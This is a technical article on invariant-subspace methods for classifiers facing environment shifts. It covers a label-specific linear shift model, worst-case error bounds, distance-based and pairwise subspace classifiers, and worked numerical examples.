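# Invariant subspaces for robust classification when environments shift features in a few label-specific directions

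## How environments move each class's features in a few directions

Invariant-subspace methods build classifiers for data that differ from the training data. A classifier assigns a label to an input, for example "tumour" or "no tumour" to a patch of a microscope slide. Its developers fit it to labelled examples, and classical theory guarantees good accuracy on further examples from the same distribution. Slides from a second hospital with different stains and scanners follow a different distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies. Invariant-subspace methods assume that a change of source moves the examples of each class in only a few directions. If that holds, developers can estimate those directions and build the classifier on the remaining ones.

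Camelyon17, a common medical test case, consists of slides of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients at five hospitals, cut into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The task is to tell whether the central square of a patch contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the tuning data, and a fifth the test data. With ordinary training, DenseNet-121, an image network from 2017, reached 84.9% accuracy at the tuning hospital and 70.3% (plus or minus six points between runs) at the test hospital, according to figures from the 2021 WILDS benchmark cited in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). One cannot tell from these figures why accuracy drops. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) names artifacts of slide staining and sample collection as features that work in the training hospitals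 and may hurt accuracy in a new one.

### Environments and spurious features

An *environment* is one source of data, such as one hospital or one camera, with its own joint distribution of features and labels. *Features* are the numbers that describe an example. They may be raw measurements, but much recent work uses the output of a late layer of a trained neural network, often several hundred numbers per image. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025), for instance, leaves a pretrained network unchanged and fits only a simple predictor on top of it. Either way, each example is a point x = (x₁, …, x_d) in d-dimensional space, and each class is a cloud of points.

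The joint distribution combines the frequency of each label with the *class-conditional distribution*, which is how the features are distributed among examples of one class. Two hospitals may differ only in label frequencies, because one treats sicker patients. Statisticians call this label shift, and fairly simple reweighting corrects for it. The harder case is when the class-conditional distributions change, so that tumour tissue itself looks different in the new hospital.

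Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the examples from all training environments and picks the classifier with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM does not distinguish patterns that hold across environments from patterns that hold only in some. For example, a standard task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to tell blond hair from other hair. Very few of the blond people in the collection are men, so networks typically learn to use gender as a clue, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* describes. Gender is then a *spurious feature*, meaning that it helps predict the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments.

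Average accuracy hides the damage because blond men are rare in the test data too. Researchers list groups of test examples, such as blond men or waterbirds photographed on land, and report the lowest accuracy among them, the *worst-group accuracy*. A stricter, theoretical measure is the *worst-case accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over all environments that a model of the environments allows, including those from which nobody has collected data.

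Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, deliberately avoid the word "spurious" because a label can itself produce a feature, as a disease produces a symptom. The correlation between them is then genuine, however much it varies between environments. The definition above depends only on whether a feature's relation to the label changes, regardless of the cause.

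### Subspaces and projection

The *span* of a few directions in feature space is the set of all points that can be reached from the origin by moving any distance along them, forwards or backwards. This set is a *subspace*. One direction spans a line through the origin, and two span a plane unless they lie along the same line. The dimension of a subspace is the smallest number of directions needed to span it.

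Two vectors are perpendicular when their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is zero. A subspace's *orthogonal complement* is the set of all vectors perpendicular to it. If the subspace is the floor of a room, the complement is the vertical line. *Orthogonal projection* splits a vector into a part inside a subspace and a part perpendicular to it, then keeps one part. When the columns of a matrix B are perpendicular vectors of length one, BBᵀx is the part of x inside their span and x − BBᵀx is the rest. For example, if the columns point along axes 1 and 2, the point (3, 5, 2) splits into (3, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 2).

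A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from a weight vector w and a constant b, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Moving the input by a vector v changes the score by w·v, so the score stays the same exactly when w is perpendicular to v. Bai and colleagues point out that running ERM on features after removing a subspace amounts to running it on the full features under the constraint that w has no component in that subspace.

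### The label-specific shift model

The central model of the subject describes an example of class y from environment e as

x = μ_y + B_y u_(e,y) + ε.

Here μ_y is a reference point for class y in feature space. B_y is a matrix with d rows and k_y columns, and each column is a direction in which environments can move the class. The vector u_(e,y) has k_y entries, which give how far environment e moves class y along each of those directions. The term ε is noise with mean zero, the ordinary variation among examples of one class in one environment.

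The reference positions, the matrices B_y and the noise distribution are the same in every environment. An environment sets only one vector u_(e,y) for each class and perhaps the label frequencies. Because all examples in a class share the same vector, a new hospital shifts the whole cloud of tumour patches along the columns of B_y without changing its shape. This assumption is restrictive because k_y is small compared with d. With 512 features and three directions per class, a new environment can shift the tumour patches along only three directions, and their distribution in the 509 perpendicular directions stays the same.

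Wu and colleagues assume almost exactly this model in their analysis. They take the first training environment as the reference, so μ_y is the mean of class y there and the first environment's shift is zero. A convention like this is necessary because adding a shift to μ_y and subtracting it from every u_(e,y) changes nothing observable. The data can determine the span of the columns of B_y, called the *shift subspace* of class y, but not the individual columns, because another set of directions with the same span describes the same movements. Wu and colleagues also assume Gaussian noise with one covariance matrix for all classes and environments, and they allow k_y to be zero for a class that never moves.

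The subspace depends on the class because a change of environment can affect different kinds of object in different ways. Consider a classifier that sorts photographs of wild birds from photographs of museum sculptures. The landscape behind the birds varies by region, while the sculptures stand before much the same white wall, under lamps that vary by museum. In pictures from a new source, the bird features therefore shift along directions that encode background, and the sculpture features along directions that encode lighting. Bai and colleagues give similar examples: birds against different backgrounds, cars of one model from different angles, and tissue from one patient under different microscopes. A single physical cause can also affect two classes differently. A stain that binds to cell nuclei will probably change the look of dense tumour tissue more than that of fat, and because a neural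 network is nonlinear, it may turn the same change of lighting into different displacements for different objects.

The smallest subspace that contains the shift subspaces of all the classes under comparison is the *joint shift span*. Its orthogonal complement is the *invariant subspace* (a name unrelated to the invariant subspaces of operator theory, which a linear map sends into themselves). Write P for the projection onto it. Every column of every B_y lies in the joint shift span, so P sends it to zero, and

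Px = Pμ_y + Pε.

Because the projection removes the environment's contribution, the projected features of class y have the same distribution in every environment. This is called *class-conditional invariance*. Bai and colleagues condition in the other direction, assuming that the distribution of the label given the projected features is stable across environments (*predictive invariance*).

Wu and colleagues observe that a constant trivially satisfies the definition of invariance, so invariant features are useful only if they also carry information about the label. Under the shift model with common Gaussian noise, this means that Pμ_y must differ between classes. The shift subspaces must also leave some dimensions free. Two classes with three shift directions each take up at most six of 512 dimensions, but a hundred classes with five directions each could take up 500, and the remaining 12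 may or may not separate the classes. The number of dimensions left depends on how much the shift subspaces of different classes overlap.

Many real changes don't fit the linear model, since an environment might stretch a class, rotate it, or move it along a curve. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, construct a two-dimensional example in which the distance from the origin determines the class and environments change the angle. No line through the origin captures that movement. A standard classifier made no errors on their training data but misclassified about 58% of the test points after the angles changed. The linear model applies only when the features make such movements straight, and the hope is that a trained network produces features that do.

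### Models with one shared subspace

Much of the theory grew out of a simpler model, which Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced to test invariant risk minimization, a training method that searches for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. There are two classes, y = +1 with probability η and y = −1 otherwise. Each example has hidden invariant features z_c and hidden environmental features z_e, both Gaussian:

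z_c ~ N(y μ_c, σ_c² I),  z_e ~ N(y μ_e, σ_e² I).

The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² of the invariant features are the same everywhere, whereas μ_e and σ_e² belong to the environment. The learner sees neither z_c nor z_e, only a mixture of them. In the linear case, in the notation of Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, the mixture is x = Az_c + Bz_e with fixed matrices A and B. Substituting the means gives

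x = y Aμ_c + B(y μ_e) + noise,

which one can match term by term with the label-specific model. The reference position of class y is y Aμ_c. Both classes have the same matrix B and hence the same shift subspace. The shifts are μ_e for the positive class and −μ_e for the negative one, so an environment that pushes one class three units along some direction pushes the other three units the opposite way.

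This model is more general than the label-specific one in one respect, because the noise variance σ_e² also changes with the environment. The changing noise enters only through B, so removing the span of B leaves PAz_c, which does not depend on the environment. The projection also preserves all the invariant features, because the model requires the columns of A and B together to be linearly independent.

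The mirror symmetry makes it easy to see how ERM goes wrong. Within a single environment the log-odds of the positive class, the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the negative class, are

2μ_c·z_c/σ_c² + 2μ_e·z_e/σ_e² + log(η/(1−η)).

A learner with unlimited data from this environment recovers all three terms, each of which improves its predictions there. But the middle term is specific to this environment. If the next environment has the mean −μ_e, the middle term favors the wrong class, on average, for every example, and if it outweighs the first term, accuracy falls below chance. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the predictor without the middle term the optimal invariant predictor. It does worse than the full formula in the training environment, but it has the lowest possible worst-case risk when the environmental means can be anything.

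They also remark that in complex data the environmental features should typically far outnumber the invariant ones, which conflicts with the premise of a few shift directions. The algebra holds whatever the sizes of the two groups, but projection is less appealing in practice when there are many directions to remove, since removing 500 out of 512 is a much more drastic intervention than removing six.

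The symmetry is an odd description of hospitals or cameras, because it rules out a brighter lamp that moves both classes the same way and an environment that moves only one class. Rosenfeld and colleagues adopted it to simplify the calculations and say that their proofs extend to arbitrary means. Wang and colleagues drop it in their model for more than two classes, where the environmental features of class y in environment e have their own mean μ_(y,e). They call the symmetry unnecessary and argue that it makes the problem look harder than it is, because it inflates the *environment complexity*, the number of training environments a method needs to find the invariant predictor given unlimited data in each. Two classes that move independently show two movements in each environment, but under the symmetry the second movement only mirrors the first.

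Shifts in the model of Wang and colleagues are only partly label-specific. Each class has its own displacement, but all classes share the matrix B, so any class can move in any direction in the span of B's columns. Any label-specific model can be rewritten in this form by choosing a B whose columns span the joint shift span, but this discards the information that birds do not move along the lighting directions or sculptures along the background directions. A learner can find the invariant subspace without that information, but needs it to predict which class will lose accuracy in a new environment.

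### Two neighbouring ideas

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen divide the hidden features of an image into "core" features, whose distribution given the class stays fixed, and "style" features, whose distribution given the class can change. Position, image quality, brightness and posture are typical style features. The boundary depends on the task: they wonder whether grey is an integral part of an elephant or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. In the version for which they prove their main theorem, style affects the image linearly through a single matrix W, so this is another model with one shared subspace. However, the shifts may affect only one class. In their first illustration, style is the direction (1, −0.75) in the plane, and only class 1 shifts along it at test time. The ordinary classifier, fitted to 20,000 points, made no errors on data like its training data but misclassified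 every shifted point of class 1, for a test error of about 51%.

Their experiment with photographs shows the same failure where the shift has no simple geometry. In the training set, people with glasses appeared in lower-quality pictures, and the test set reversed this. A five-layer convolutional network misclassified about 2% of new images from the training distribution and 65% of the reversed ones. These results are from 2017 and a small network, but the cause is the same as in the CelebA hair example, where training also rewards a shortcut.

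In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) assume that a known variable c, such as the colour of a handwritten digit or the identity of a patient, explains the whole change. The label frequencies stay fixed, and so does the distribution of the input given both c and the label. Only the frequency of each value of c within each class changes. For example, a photographer's choice of camera may depend on the kind of object being photographed. They trained a small network on images of the digits 5, 6 and 9, with two colours reserved for each digit. The network had perfect accuracy on new images in the familiar colours, but did worse than random guessing when digits appeared in another digit's colours.

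That definition is easy to connect to the subspace models, although it doesn't include subspaces. Suppose each value of c displaces the features of class y by some vector in the span of B_y. The mean of the class in environment e is then μ_y plus the average displacement, weighted by how often each value of c occurs there. This average corresponds to B_y u_(e,y). The correspondence is imperfect because a new mix of values of c also changes the shape of the class's distribution within the shift subspace, while the label-specific model only allows the distribution to move. The two descriptions agree on the invariant subspace. The main practical difference is that Galstyan and colleagues need c for every training example, while the subspace models require only the environment each example came from.

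### A running example in three dimensions

The smallest case with different shift subspaces for different classes needs three features and two classes. The first class has its mean at (1, 0, 1) and the second at (−1, 0, −1). Both are equally frequent, and the noise is Gaussian with variance one in every direction. Environments move the first class along axis 1 and the second class along axis 2, so that

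first class: x = (1 + s, 0, 1) + ε,
second class: x = (−1, t, −1) + ε,

with numbers s and t that depend on the environment. The shift subspace of the first class is axis 1 and that of the second is axis 2. The joint shift span is the plane of these two axes, and axis 3 is the invariant subspace. Along it the classes sit at 1 and −1 wherever the data come from.

Wu and colleagues give a similar example. Their classes start at (−1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1), also with unit noise, and move to (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, −1) in the new environment. The first class has shifted by (0, 1, 2) and the second by (0, 1, −2), so each class moves in a single direction, and the two directions differ. Both classes move up by one on the second coordinate, so it still correlates with the label in the same way. On the third coordinate the classes swap places, which reverses its correlation with the label, and Wu and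 colleagues call it a label-flipping feature.

In the running example, suppose all training data come from environments without shifts, so s = t = 0. The best classifier for two equally frequent Gaussian classes with the same round noise assigns each point to the nearer mean. Here that means adding the first and third coordinates and predicting the first class when the sum is positive. The sum has mean 2 for the first class and −2 for the second, with standard deviation √2 in both. ERM with enough data finds this classifier, which is correct with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 92.1%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z.

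If a new environment moves the first class by s, the mean of that class's sum becomes 2 + s and its accuracy becomes Φ((2 + s)/√2).

| Shift s of the first class | Accuracy on first class | Accuracy on second class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | over 99.9% | 92.1% | 96.1% |
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| −1 | 76.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| −2 | 50.0% | 92.1% | 71.1% |
| −4 | 7.9% | 92.1% | 50.0% |

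At s = −4 the first class is at (−3, 0, 1). Its third coordinate still favors the correct label, but the first coordinate outweighs it, and accuracy on the class drops to 7.9%. Average accuracy across the two classes is 50%, which is chance level. In an environment with a positive shift, the same classifier would have been more accurate than in training, so a single successful transfer is weak evidence of robustness.

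The part of a weight vector that lies in the joint shift span is its *leakage*. The weight vector (1, 0, 1) has leakage (1, 0, 0). Its weight on axis 2 is zero, so changing t does not affect accuracy on the second class. That weight happens to be zero because of the training data. If the data had come from an environment with t = 2, the second class would have been centred at (−1, 2, −1), and axis 2 would have helped separate the classes. The best classifier in that environment has weights (1, −1, 1) and an accuracy of 95.8%, but its accuracy on the second class falls to 28.2% in an environment with t = −2.

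Pooling many environments reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If the first class lies at various places along axis 1 in the training data, ERM will usually put less weight on that axis. But logistic regression, the standard linear method, sets the weight on axis 1 to exactly zero only if the two classes have the same average position on it in the pooled data. In this example, that requires the shifts of the first class to average −2. Otherwise some weight remains, and a large enough shift in the wrong direction makes the classifier fail. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove more generally that, in their linear style model, logistic regression on pooled data has infinite worst-case loss with probability one when style shifts can be arbitrarily large.

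## Which directions a robust classifier has to ignore

In the running example, leakage did little harm while the shifts were small. Suppose instead that an environment can move a class any distance along its shift subspace. Real hospitals and cameras don't produce unlimited shifts, and bounding the shifts changes the answer, but the unlimited case can be solved exactly in a few lines of algebra.

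### Linear classifiers with leakage

Take a linear classifier that predicts the first class when w·x + b is positive. In an environment that shifts the first class by B_1u, the average score of that class is

w·μ_1 + b + (B_1ᵀw)·u,

where B_1ᵀw lists the dot products of w with the columns of B_1. Unless w is perpendicular to the shift subspace, they are not all zero. Consider then the environments with u = −tB_1ᵀw for a positive number t. They lower the average score by t‖B_1ᵀw‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. As t grows, the score falls without limit while the noise keeps the same distribution, so the error on the first class approaches 100%. The same argument applies to the second class with the sign reversed.

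None of this requires Gaussian noise. With a small weight, the classifier still fails, but only after a class shifts farther. In the running example with b = 0, the average score of the first class reaches zero at s = −11 with weights (0.1, 0, 1) and at s = −101 with weights (0.01, 0, 1).

How much overall accuracy falls depends on how the two classes shift relative to each other. Suppose the classes are equally frequent. If w has a component in the shift subspace of only one class, the worst-case error is at least 50%, because that class can fail completely while the other keeps its usual error. If w has a component in both subspaces and the shifts are independent, both classes can fail in the same environment, and the worst-case error approaches 100%. It also approaches 100% under the mirrored shifts of Rosenfeld and colleagues. If both classes always shift by the same vector, a shift that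 makes one class fail lowers the other's error, so the worst-case error approaches 50%.

A linear classifier therefore has to ignore the whole joint shift span to keep its worst-case error below 50%. A nonlinear classifier can make some use of a shift direction without failing, which leaves open whether it can also achieve a lower worst-case error.

### The lowest worst-case error for two classes

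It cannot, at least under the following assumptions. There are two equally frequent classes, the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, and environments choose the shifts of the two classes independently and without limit. Let P be the projection onto the invariant subspace and let

Δ = ‖P(μ_1 − μ_2)‖

be the length of the mean difference after projecting out the joint shift span. The lowest worst-case error of any classifier, linear or not, is then Φ(−Δ/2σ).

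The proof has two halves. For the lower bound, consider all the places where the centre of class y can lie. They form the set μ_y + span(B_y), an *affine subspace*, meaning a subspace moved away from the origin. The vector from a point of the second class's set to a point of the first's is

(μ_1 − μ_2) + B_1u_1 − B_2u_2.

As u_1 and u_2 vary, B_1u_1 − B_2u_2 takes every value in the joint shift span. Some choice of u_1 and u_2 therefore cancels the part of μ_1 − μ_2 inside that span and leaves only the perpendicular part, which has length Δ. In that environment the two class centres are Δ apart, so even a classifier designed for it alone has an error rate of at least Φ(−Δ/2σ), the minimum for two equally frequent Gaussian classes at that distance. The same bound applies to a classifier that has to work in every environment.

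The upper bound comes from a linear classifier with weight vector w = P(μ_1 − μ_2) and a threshold halfway between the projected means. In every environment, its scores relative to the threshold have mean Δ²/2 for the first class and −Δ²/2 for the second, with standard deviation σΔ for both. The error is therefore Φ(−Δ/2σ) in every environment, which matches the lower bound. If Δ is zero, the two affine subspaces meet, and no classifier can guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

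In the running example, projection turns the mean difference (2, 0, 2) into (0, 0, 2), so Δ = 2. The two class centres are closest at (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), when s = −2 and t = 0. The projected rule uses only the sign of the third coordinate and is correct with probability Φ(1) ≈ 84.1% in every environment. In the training environment, this is eight percentage points below the ERM rule's 92.1%. The two rules are equally accurate at almost exactly s = −1, and the projected rule is better for more negative s.

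Some of the assumptions are unnecessary. The projected rule has the same error on both classes, so its accuracy stays the same when a new environment also changes the label frequencies, and no other rule has a lower worst-case error on the class it classifies less accurately.

Independence of the shifts matters less than the proof suggests. Suppose that both classes always move by the same vector. Their centres then never come closer together, and the lower bound needs another argument. Draw the common shift at random, with variance τ² in every direction of the span. To a classifier that sees one example at a time, each class is now a Gaussian cloud stretched along the span, and the squared distance between the classes in units of noise is

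Δ²/σ² + r²/(σ² + τ²),

where r is the length of the mean difference inside the span. As τ grows, the second term vanishes and the lowest average error rises to Φ(−Δ/2σ). The worst case can't be better than the average, so the bound is the same as before. It would not hold for a classifier that receives many unlabelled examples from the new environment at once, because it could first locate the two clouds and then separate them.

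*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) makes a similar comparison for an adversary who perturbs individual test examples from two Gaussian classes. A classifier that first projects onto a robust subspace has slightly higher error on clean data than the best clean-data classifier, but the perturbations barely affect it. The same perturbations push the best clean-data classifier's error close to one half, because outside the robust subspace the mean difference is spread over many coordinates, which an adversary can exploit.

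*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows more generally that a classifier robust to small perturbations exists if each class concentrates on a set and examples of one class rarely fall near the sets of the others. In one of the paper's illustrations, the classes lie close to two perpendicular planes through the origin. Few examples lie near the intersection of the planes, so the classifier rarely fails. In the shift model, an environment can put a whole class at the intersection, so the guarantee no longer holds.

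### Correlated noise

Real features rarely have equal and independent noise. Suppose the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the same for both classes. Multiplying every example by Σ^(−1/2) turns the noise into independent noise of variance one, a step known as *whitening*. It also turns the means into Σ^(−1/2)μ_y and the shift matrices into Σ^(−1/2)B_y. The two-class result then applies with σ = 1. In the original coordinates, let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the invariant subspace, and write δ = μ_1 − μ_2. The separation that matters is

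Δ_Σ² = (Qᵀδ)ᵀ(QᵀΣQ)⁻¹(Qᵀδ),

and the lowest worst-case error is Φ(−Δ_Σ/2). The same classifier results from projecting first and then fitting the standard linear discriminant to the projected data. The noise therefore changes the weights within the invariant subspace but not the subspace itself.

Adding a fourth feature to the running example shows how much difference this can make. The new feature has mean zero in both classes, and its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise of the third feature. Alone, it carries no information about the label, but the classifier can use it to predict part of the noise in the third feature and subtract that part, with weights proportional to (1, −0.8) on features 3 and 4. Then Δ_Σ² = 4/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 11.1, and accuracy rises from 84.1% to 95.2% in every environment.

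This works only if environments cannot shift the fourth feature. If they can shift either class along axis 4, that axis becomes part of the joint shift span and the best guarantee returns to 84.1%. So a feature can be spurious even if it does not separate the classes at all.

### Three or more classes

With two classes, a robust classifier should remove the joint shift span. With more than two, removing every class's shift directions from every example can discard a lot of useful information, because the choice between any two classes is affected only by the shifts of those two.

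A two-dimensional example shows how ignoring a direction can reduce accuracy. Three equally frequent classes have means (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 4), with noise of variance 1 along each axis. Only the third class shifts, along axis 1.

Removing axis 1 for every class leaves the second coordinate, on which the first two classes both have mean 0 and the third has mean 4. The best rule predicts the third class when this coordinate exceeds 2 and otherwise guesses between the first two. Its accuracy is ⅔ × Φ(2), about 65%.

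Pairwise rules avoid the guess because neither of the first two classes moves, so the rule that separates them can use axis 1. That rule uses the sign of the first coordinate and has an error of 2.3%. The rules that compare either class with the third must ignore axis 1, and both test whether the second coordinate exceeds 2. Together, the three rules predict the third class if the second coordinate exceeds 2, and otherwise choose between the first two classes by the sign of the first coordinate. Accuracy is 95.5% on each of the first two classes and 97.7% on the third, wherever the third class has moved.

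The same reasoning gives a guarantee for any number of classes. Let Δ_yz be the difference between the means of classes y and z after projecting out only those two classes' shift subspaces. If the classifier predicts the class that wins all its pairwise comparisons, it misclassifies an example of class y only when y loses at least one comparison. Accuracy on class y is therefore at least 1 − Σ_z Φ(−Δ_yz/2σ), summed over the other classes. In the planar example this gives 95.4%, close to the true value. With hundreds of classes the bound may be loose. There may also be no overall winner, because class A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so the classifier needs a tie-breaking rule.

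Pairwise comparisons keep more dimensions than removing every class's shift directions, and the advantage grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes, five shift directions per class and 512 features, each pairwise comparison can use at least 502 dimensions, while removing every class's directions may leave only 12.

A neural network's ordinary final layer cannot exploit the fact that shifts are label-specific. It gives class y a score w_y·x + b_y and predicts the class with the highest score. By the argument for two classes, some environment will make examples of class y score higher for class z than for y unless w_y − w_z is perpendicular to the shift subspace of y. Since this must hold for every z, all the weight vectors must have the same component in that subspace. It must also hold for every y, so the difference between any two weight vectors must be perpendicular to the shift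 subspaces of all the classes. In the planar example, such a layer can only use axis 2 and can't exceed 65% however much data it trains on. A classifier needs either separate pairwise rules or scores that are not linear in x to exploit label-specific shifts.

### Scoring each class by its distance

A simple nonlinear score is the distance from x to the affine subspace μ_y + span(B_y). If the columns of B_y are perpendicular and have length one, its square is

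D_y(x)² = ‖x − μ_y‖² − ‖B_yᵀ(x − μ_y)‖².

The classifier computes D_y for every class y and predicts the class with the smallest value. Moving an example of class y along that class's shift subspace doesn't change D_y. If the noise is correlated, the classifier whitens the features before computing D_y.

For a given u, the Gaussian likelihood of x under class y falls as ‖x − μ_y − B_yu‖ grows. Because u is unknown, the classifier uses the value that minimizes this distance for each class, and the minimum is D_y(x). The score compares two of these best fits, which makes it a *generalized likelihood ratio*.

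In the running example the distance rule predicts the first class when

x_2² + (x_3 − 1)² < (x_1 + 1)² + (x_3 + 1)².

This rule uses axes 1 and 2, both of which shift. Numerical integration gives the following average accuracies.

| Shifts (s, t) | ERM rule | Projected rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 92.1% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| (−2, 0) | 71.1% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| (−4, 0) | 50.0% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
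| (−10, 10) | 46.1% | 84.1% | over 99.9% |

The second row is the worst environment for the distance rule because the two classes are as close together as possible. Axes 1 and 2 carry only noise there, but the distance rule still counts them, so it scores about two points lower than the projected rule. Elsewhere the distance rule does better. When the first class shifts far along axis 1, it occupies a region where the second class never appears, so its position identifies it. The projected rule discards this information. It has the best worst case, but someone who expects a varied mix of environments may reasonably prefer the distance rule.

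#### Subspaces of unequal dimension

Raw distances favour classes with many shift directions because each direction is a free parameter that can fit noise. An example's expected squared distance to its own class is therefore σ²(d − k_y), which decreases as k_y increases. Suppose one class has 30 shift directions and a second has none, the noise has variance one, and the centre of the second class lies 5 units from the affine subspace of the first. A linear rule that projects out the 30 directions has an error of 0.6%, but the raw distance rule assigns about 65% of the second class to the first.

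Adding σ² to the squared distance for every shift direction makes the expected values equal again and lowers the error on the static class to about 3%. The error is still above 0.6% because the noise along the 30 directions still affects the comparison.

A different correction follows from treating the shifts as random. Sokolić, Renna and colleagues (2015), in *Mismatch in the Classification of Linear Subspaces*, model each class as a Gaussian cloud stretched along a subspace, and the density of such a cloud contains the determinant of its covariance matrix. If shifts have variance τ² in each direction, that determinant adds

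k_y σ² log(1 + τ²/σ²)

to the squared distance. The likelihood also contains a term for the position along the subspace, which becomes negligible when τ is large. The reason for the penalty is that a class spread over a large region has a low density at any one point.

For shifts with ten times the standard deviation of the noise, the penalty is about 4.6σ² per direction, or 138 for the 30 directions above. With this penalty, the classifier would misclassify most of the moving class whenever its centre came within about nine units of the point closest to the static class. That hardly ever happens, because a typical random shift in this model is about 55 units long, so the penalty is sensible on average. But it grows without limit as τ does, so for shifts of unlimited size the likelihood gives no usable constant, and one has to balance the worst-case errors of the classes directly.

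#### Older methods of the same kind

According to Fukui (2020), in *Subspace Methods*, Satosi Watanabe and Taizo Iijima independently developed classifiers of this type around 1970. Their method fits a subspace to each class's training examples by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. It then assigns a new example to the class whose subspace matches it best. Japanese industry used the method to read handwritten Chinese characters. Fukui also reports that plain subspace classifiers were often not accurate enough, because the method fits each subspace without regard to the other classes.

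These subspaces contain everything that varies within a class, whereas a shift subspace contains only what varies between environments. The difference disappears when the environment causes most of the variation. In photographs of faces, for example, the person is the class and the lighting is the environment. If skin reflects light like a matte surface, the images of each person under all possible lighting lie close to a different low-dimensional subspace. Huang, Qiu and Calderbank (2015), in *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification*, put the dimension of each subspace at nine, for images of more than a thousand pixels.

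The face subspaces all pass through the origin, which is the black image. Δ is therefore zero for every pair of people, and the best worst-case guarantee is a coin toss, as it should be for photographs taken in the dark. Under ordinary lighting the picture is much better. Huang and colleagues describe the position of two subspaces by their principal angles θ_i, found by taking the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, then the smallest among the directions perpendicular to those, and so on. When there is little noise, their bound on the error for an example with coordinates α_i in its own subspace is roughly

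½ exp(−Σ_i α_i² sin²θ_i / 8σ²).

The bound is one half at the origin and falls quickly as an example moves away along directions that the other class does not share. The distance rule did so well in the last row of the table for the same reason.

Radar and sonar engineers studied a closely related problem. Friedlander and Scharf (1994), in *Matched subspace detectors*, considered a signal in one subspace, interference in another, and added broadband noise. The strength of the interference is unknown, like the shift of a new environment. They derived the generalized likelihood ratio and showed that it is the most powerful test among those invariant to certain transformations of the measurement. Scharf and Kraut (1998), in *Geometries, invariances, and SNR interpretations of matched and adaptive subspace detectors*, described the geometry of the simplest cases, which have no interference. The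 detector whitens the measurement and projects it onto the whitened signal, so a translation perpendicular to that signal has no effect.

Such results rest on the general fact, stated in *Adaptive Radar Detection of a Subspace Signal* (2015), that every invariant test is a function of one statistic, called the maximal invariant. For a classifier whose decisions must not change when x shifts by any vector in the joint shift span, that statistic is Px. The minimax result for two classes is stronger in that it compares the projected rule with all rules, not just the invariant ones. With three classes, requiring invariance is too strict. In the planar example, it would force the classifier to ignore axis 1 and leave it at 65%.

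Chowdhury, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran an industrial test of a distance score in *Subspace Representations for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in 3-D Surface Inspection*. They trained networks to find dents in simulated surfaces and applied them to scans of real objects. From the features of one network, they fitted one subspace to normal patches and another to dented ones, and used the difference between a patch's distances to the two subspaces as the decision margin. They prove that a shift lying in both subspaces leaves the margin unchanged, and that any other shift changes it by at most the sum of the lengths of its components orthogonal to each subspace.

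The two subspaces contained 85% and 98% of the squared length of the measured shift from simulated to real surfaces. Adding this shift to the simulated features moved the distance margin by 4.8 of its standard deviations and the margin of a logistic classifier by 14.9. Even the smaller move is too large for a fixed threshold. Every rule that Chowdhury and colleagues compared flagged at least 40% of good patches as defective, and the distance rule ranked real defects no better than the other rules did. The distance rule made the threshold less sensitive to this shift, but which rule moved least depended on the shift.

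### Class-specific projections without test labels

For more than two classes, Wang and colleagues' algorithm pools the shift directions of all the classes and removes the whole set from every example. They note that a feature that is spurious for one label may be essential for another, and that class-specific transformations could address this. They reject such transformations as infeasible "as we do not know the class labels during testing".

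Singla and Feizi (2021), cited for the observation about features, examined 232 classes of the ImageNet photo collection in *Salient ImageNet*. For each class, they took the five features of a trained network that contributed most to predicting it and asked crowd workers whether each feature showed the object or something else in the picture. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such feature. Singla and Feizi did not measure whether the features shift between environments. They also chose many of the classes for their unusually high or low accuracy, so the share of classes affected may differ in ImageNet as a whole. Still, it is plausible that the directions worth ignoring depend on the class.

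The objection about test labels fails because the classifier does not need to know an example's true class before applying a transformation. The distance rule applies every class's transformation to every example and compares the results, and the pairwise rules do much the same with pairs. Subspace classifiers have worked this way since about 1970. More recently, Raitoharju and Iosifidis (2019), in *Null Space Analysis for Class-Specific Discriminant Learning*, learn a projection for a single class of interest, such as one person to be identified, using directions in which that class's training examples do not vary. The same projection applies to anyone who appears before the camera.

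The distance rule adds little computation. With a hundred classes and five shift directions per class, it needs about 600 dot products per example, compared with 100 for an ordinary final layer. Both are tiny compared with the computation in the network that produces the features. Making scores comparable across classes is harder, which is why subspaces of unequal dimension need a correction.

Wang and colleagues remove one shared set of directions, which loses nothing in two settings. The first is their own model, where all classes share the same shift directions, so a classifier has to ignore all of them when separating any pair of classes. The second is a classifier whose final layer computes one linear score per class, because it could not use the class-specific structure.

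Removing all the shift directions for every class is also safer when the estimated shift subspaces are wrong. Suppose a new environment in the planar example moves the first class to (−2, 0) and the second to (2, 0), although neither moved in the training data. The pairwise rules then confuse the two classes almost every time, and their overall accuracy drops from 96% to 34%. The classifier that ignores axis 1 for every class stays at 65%.

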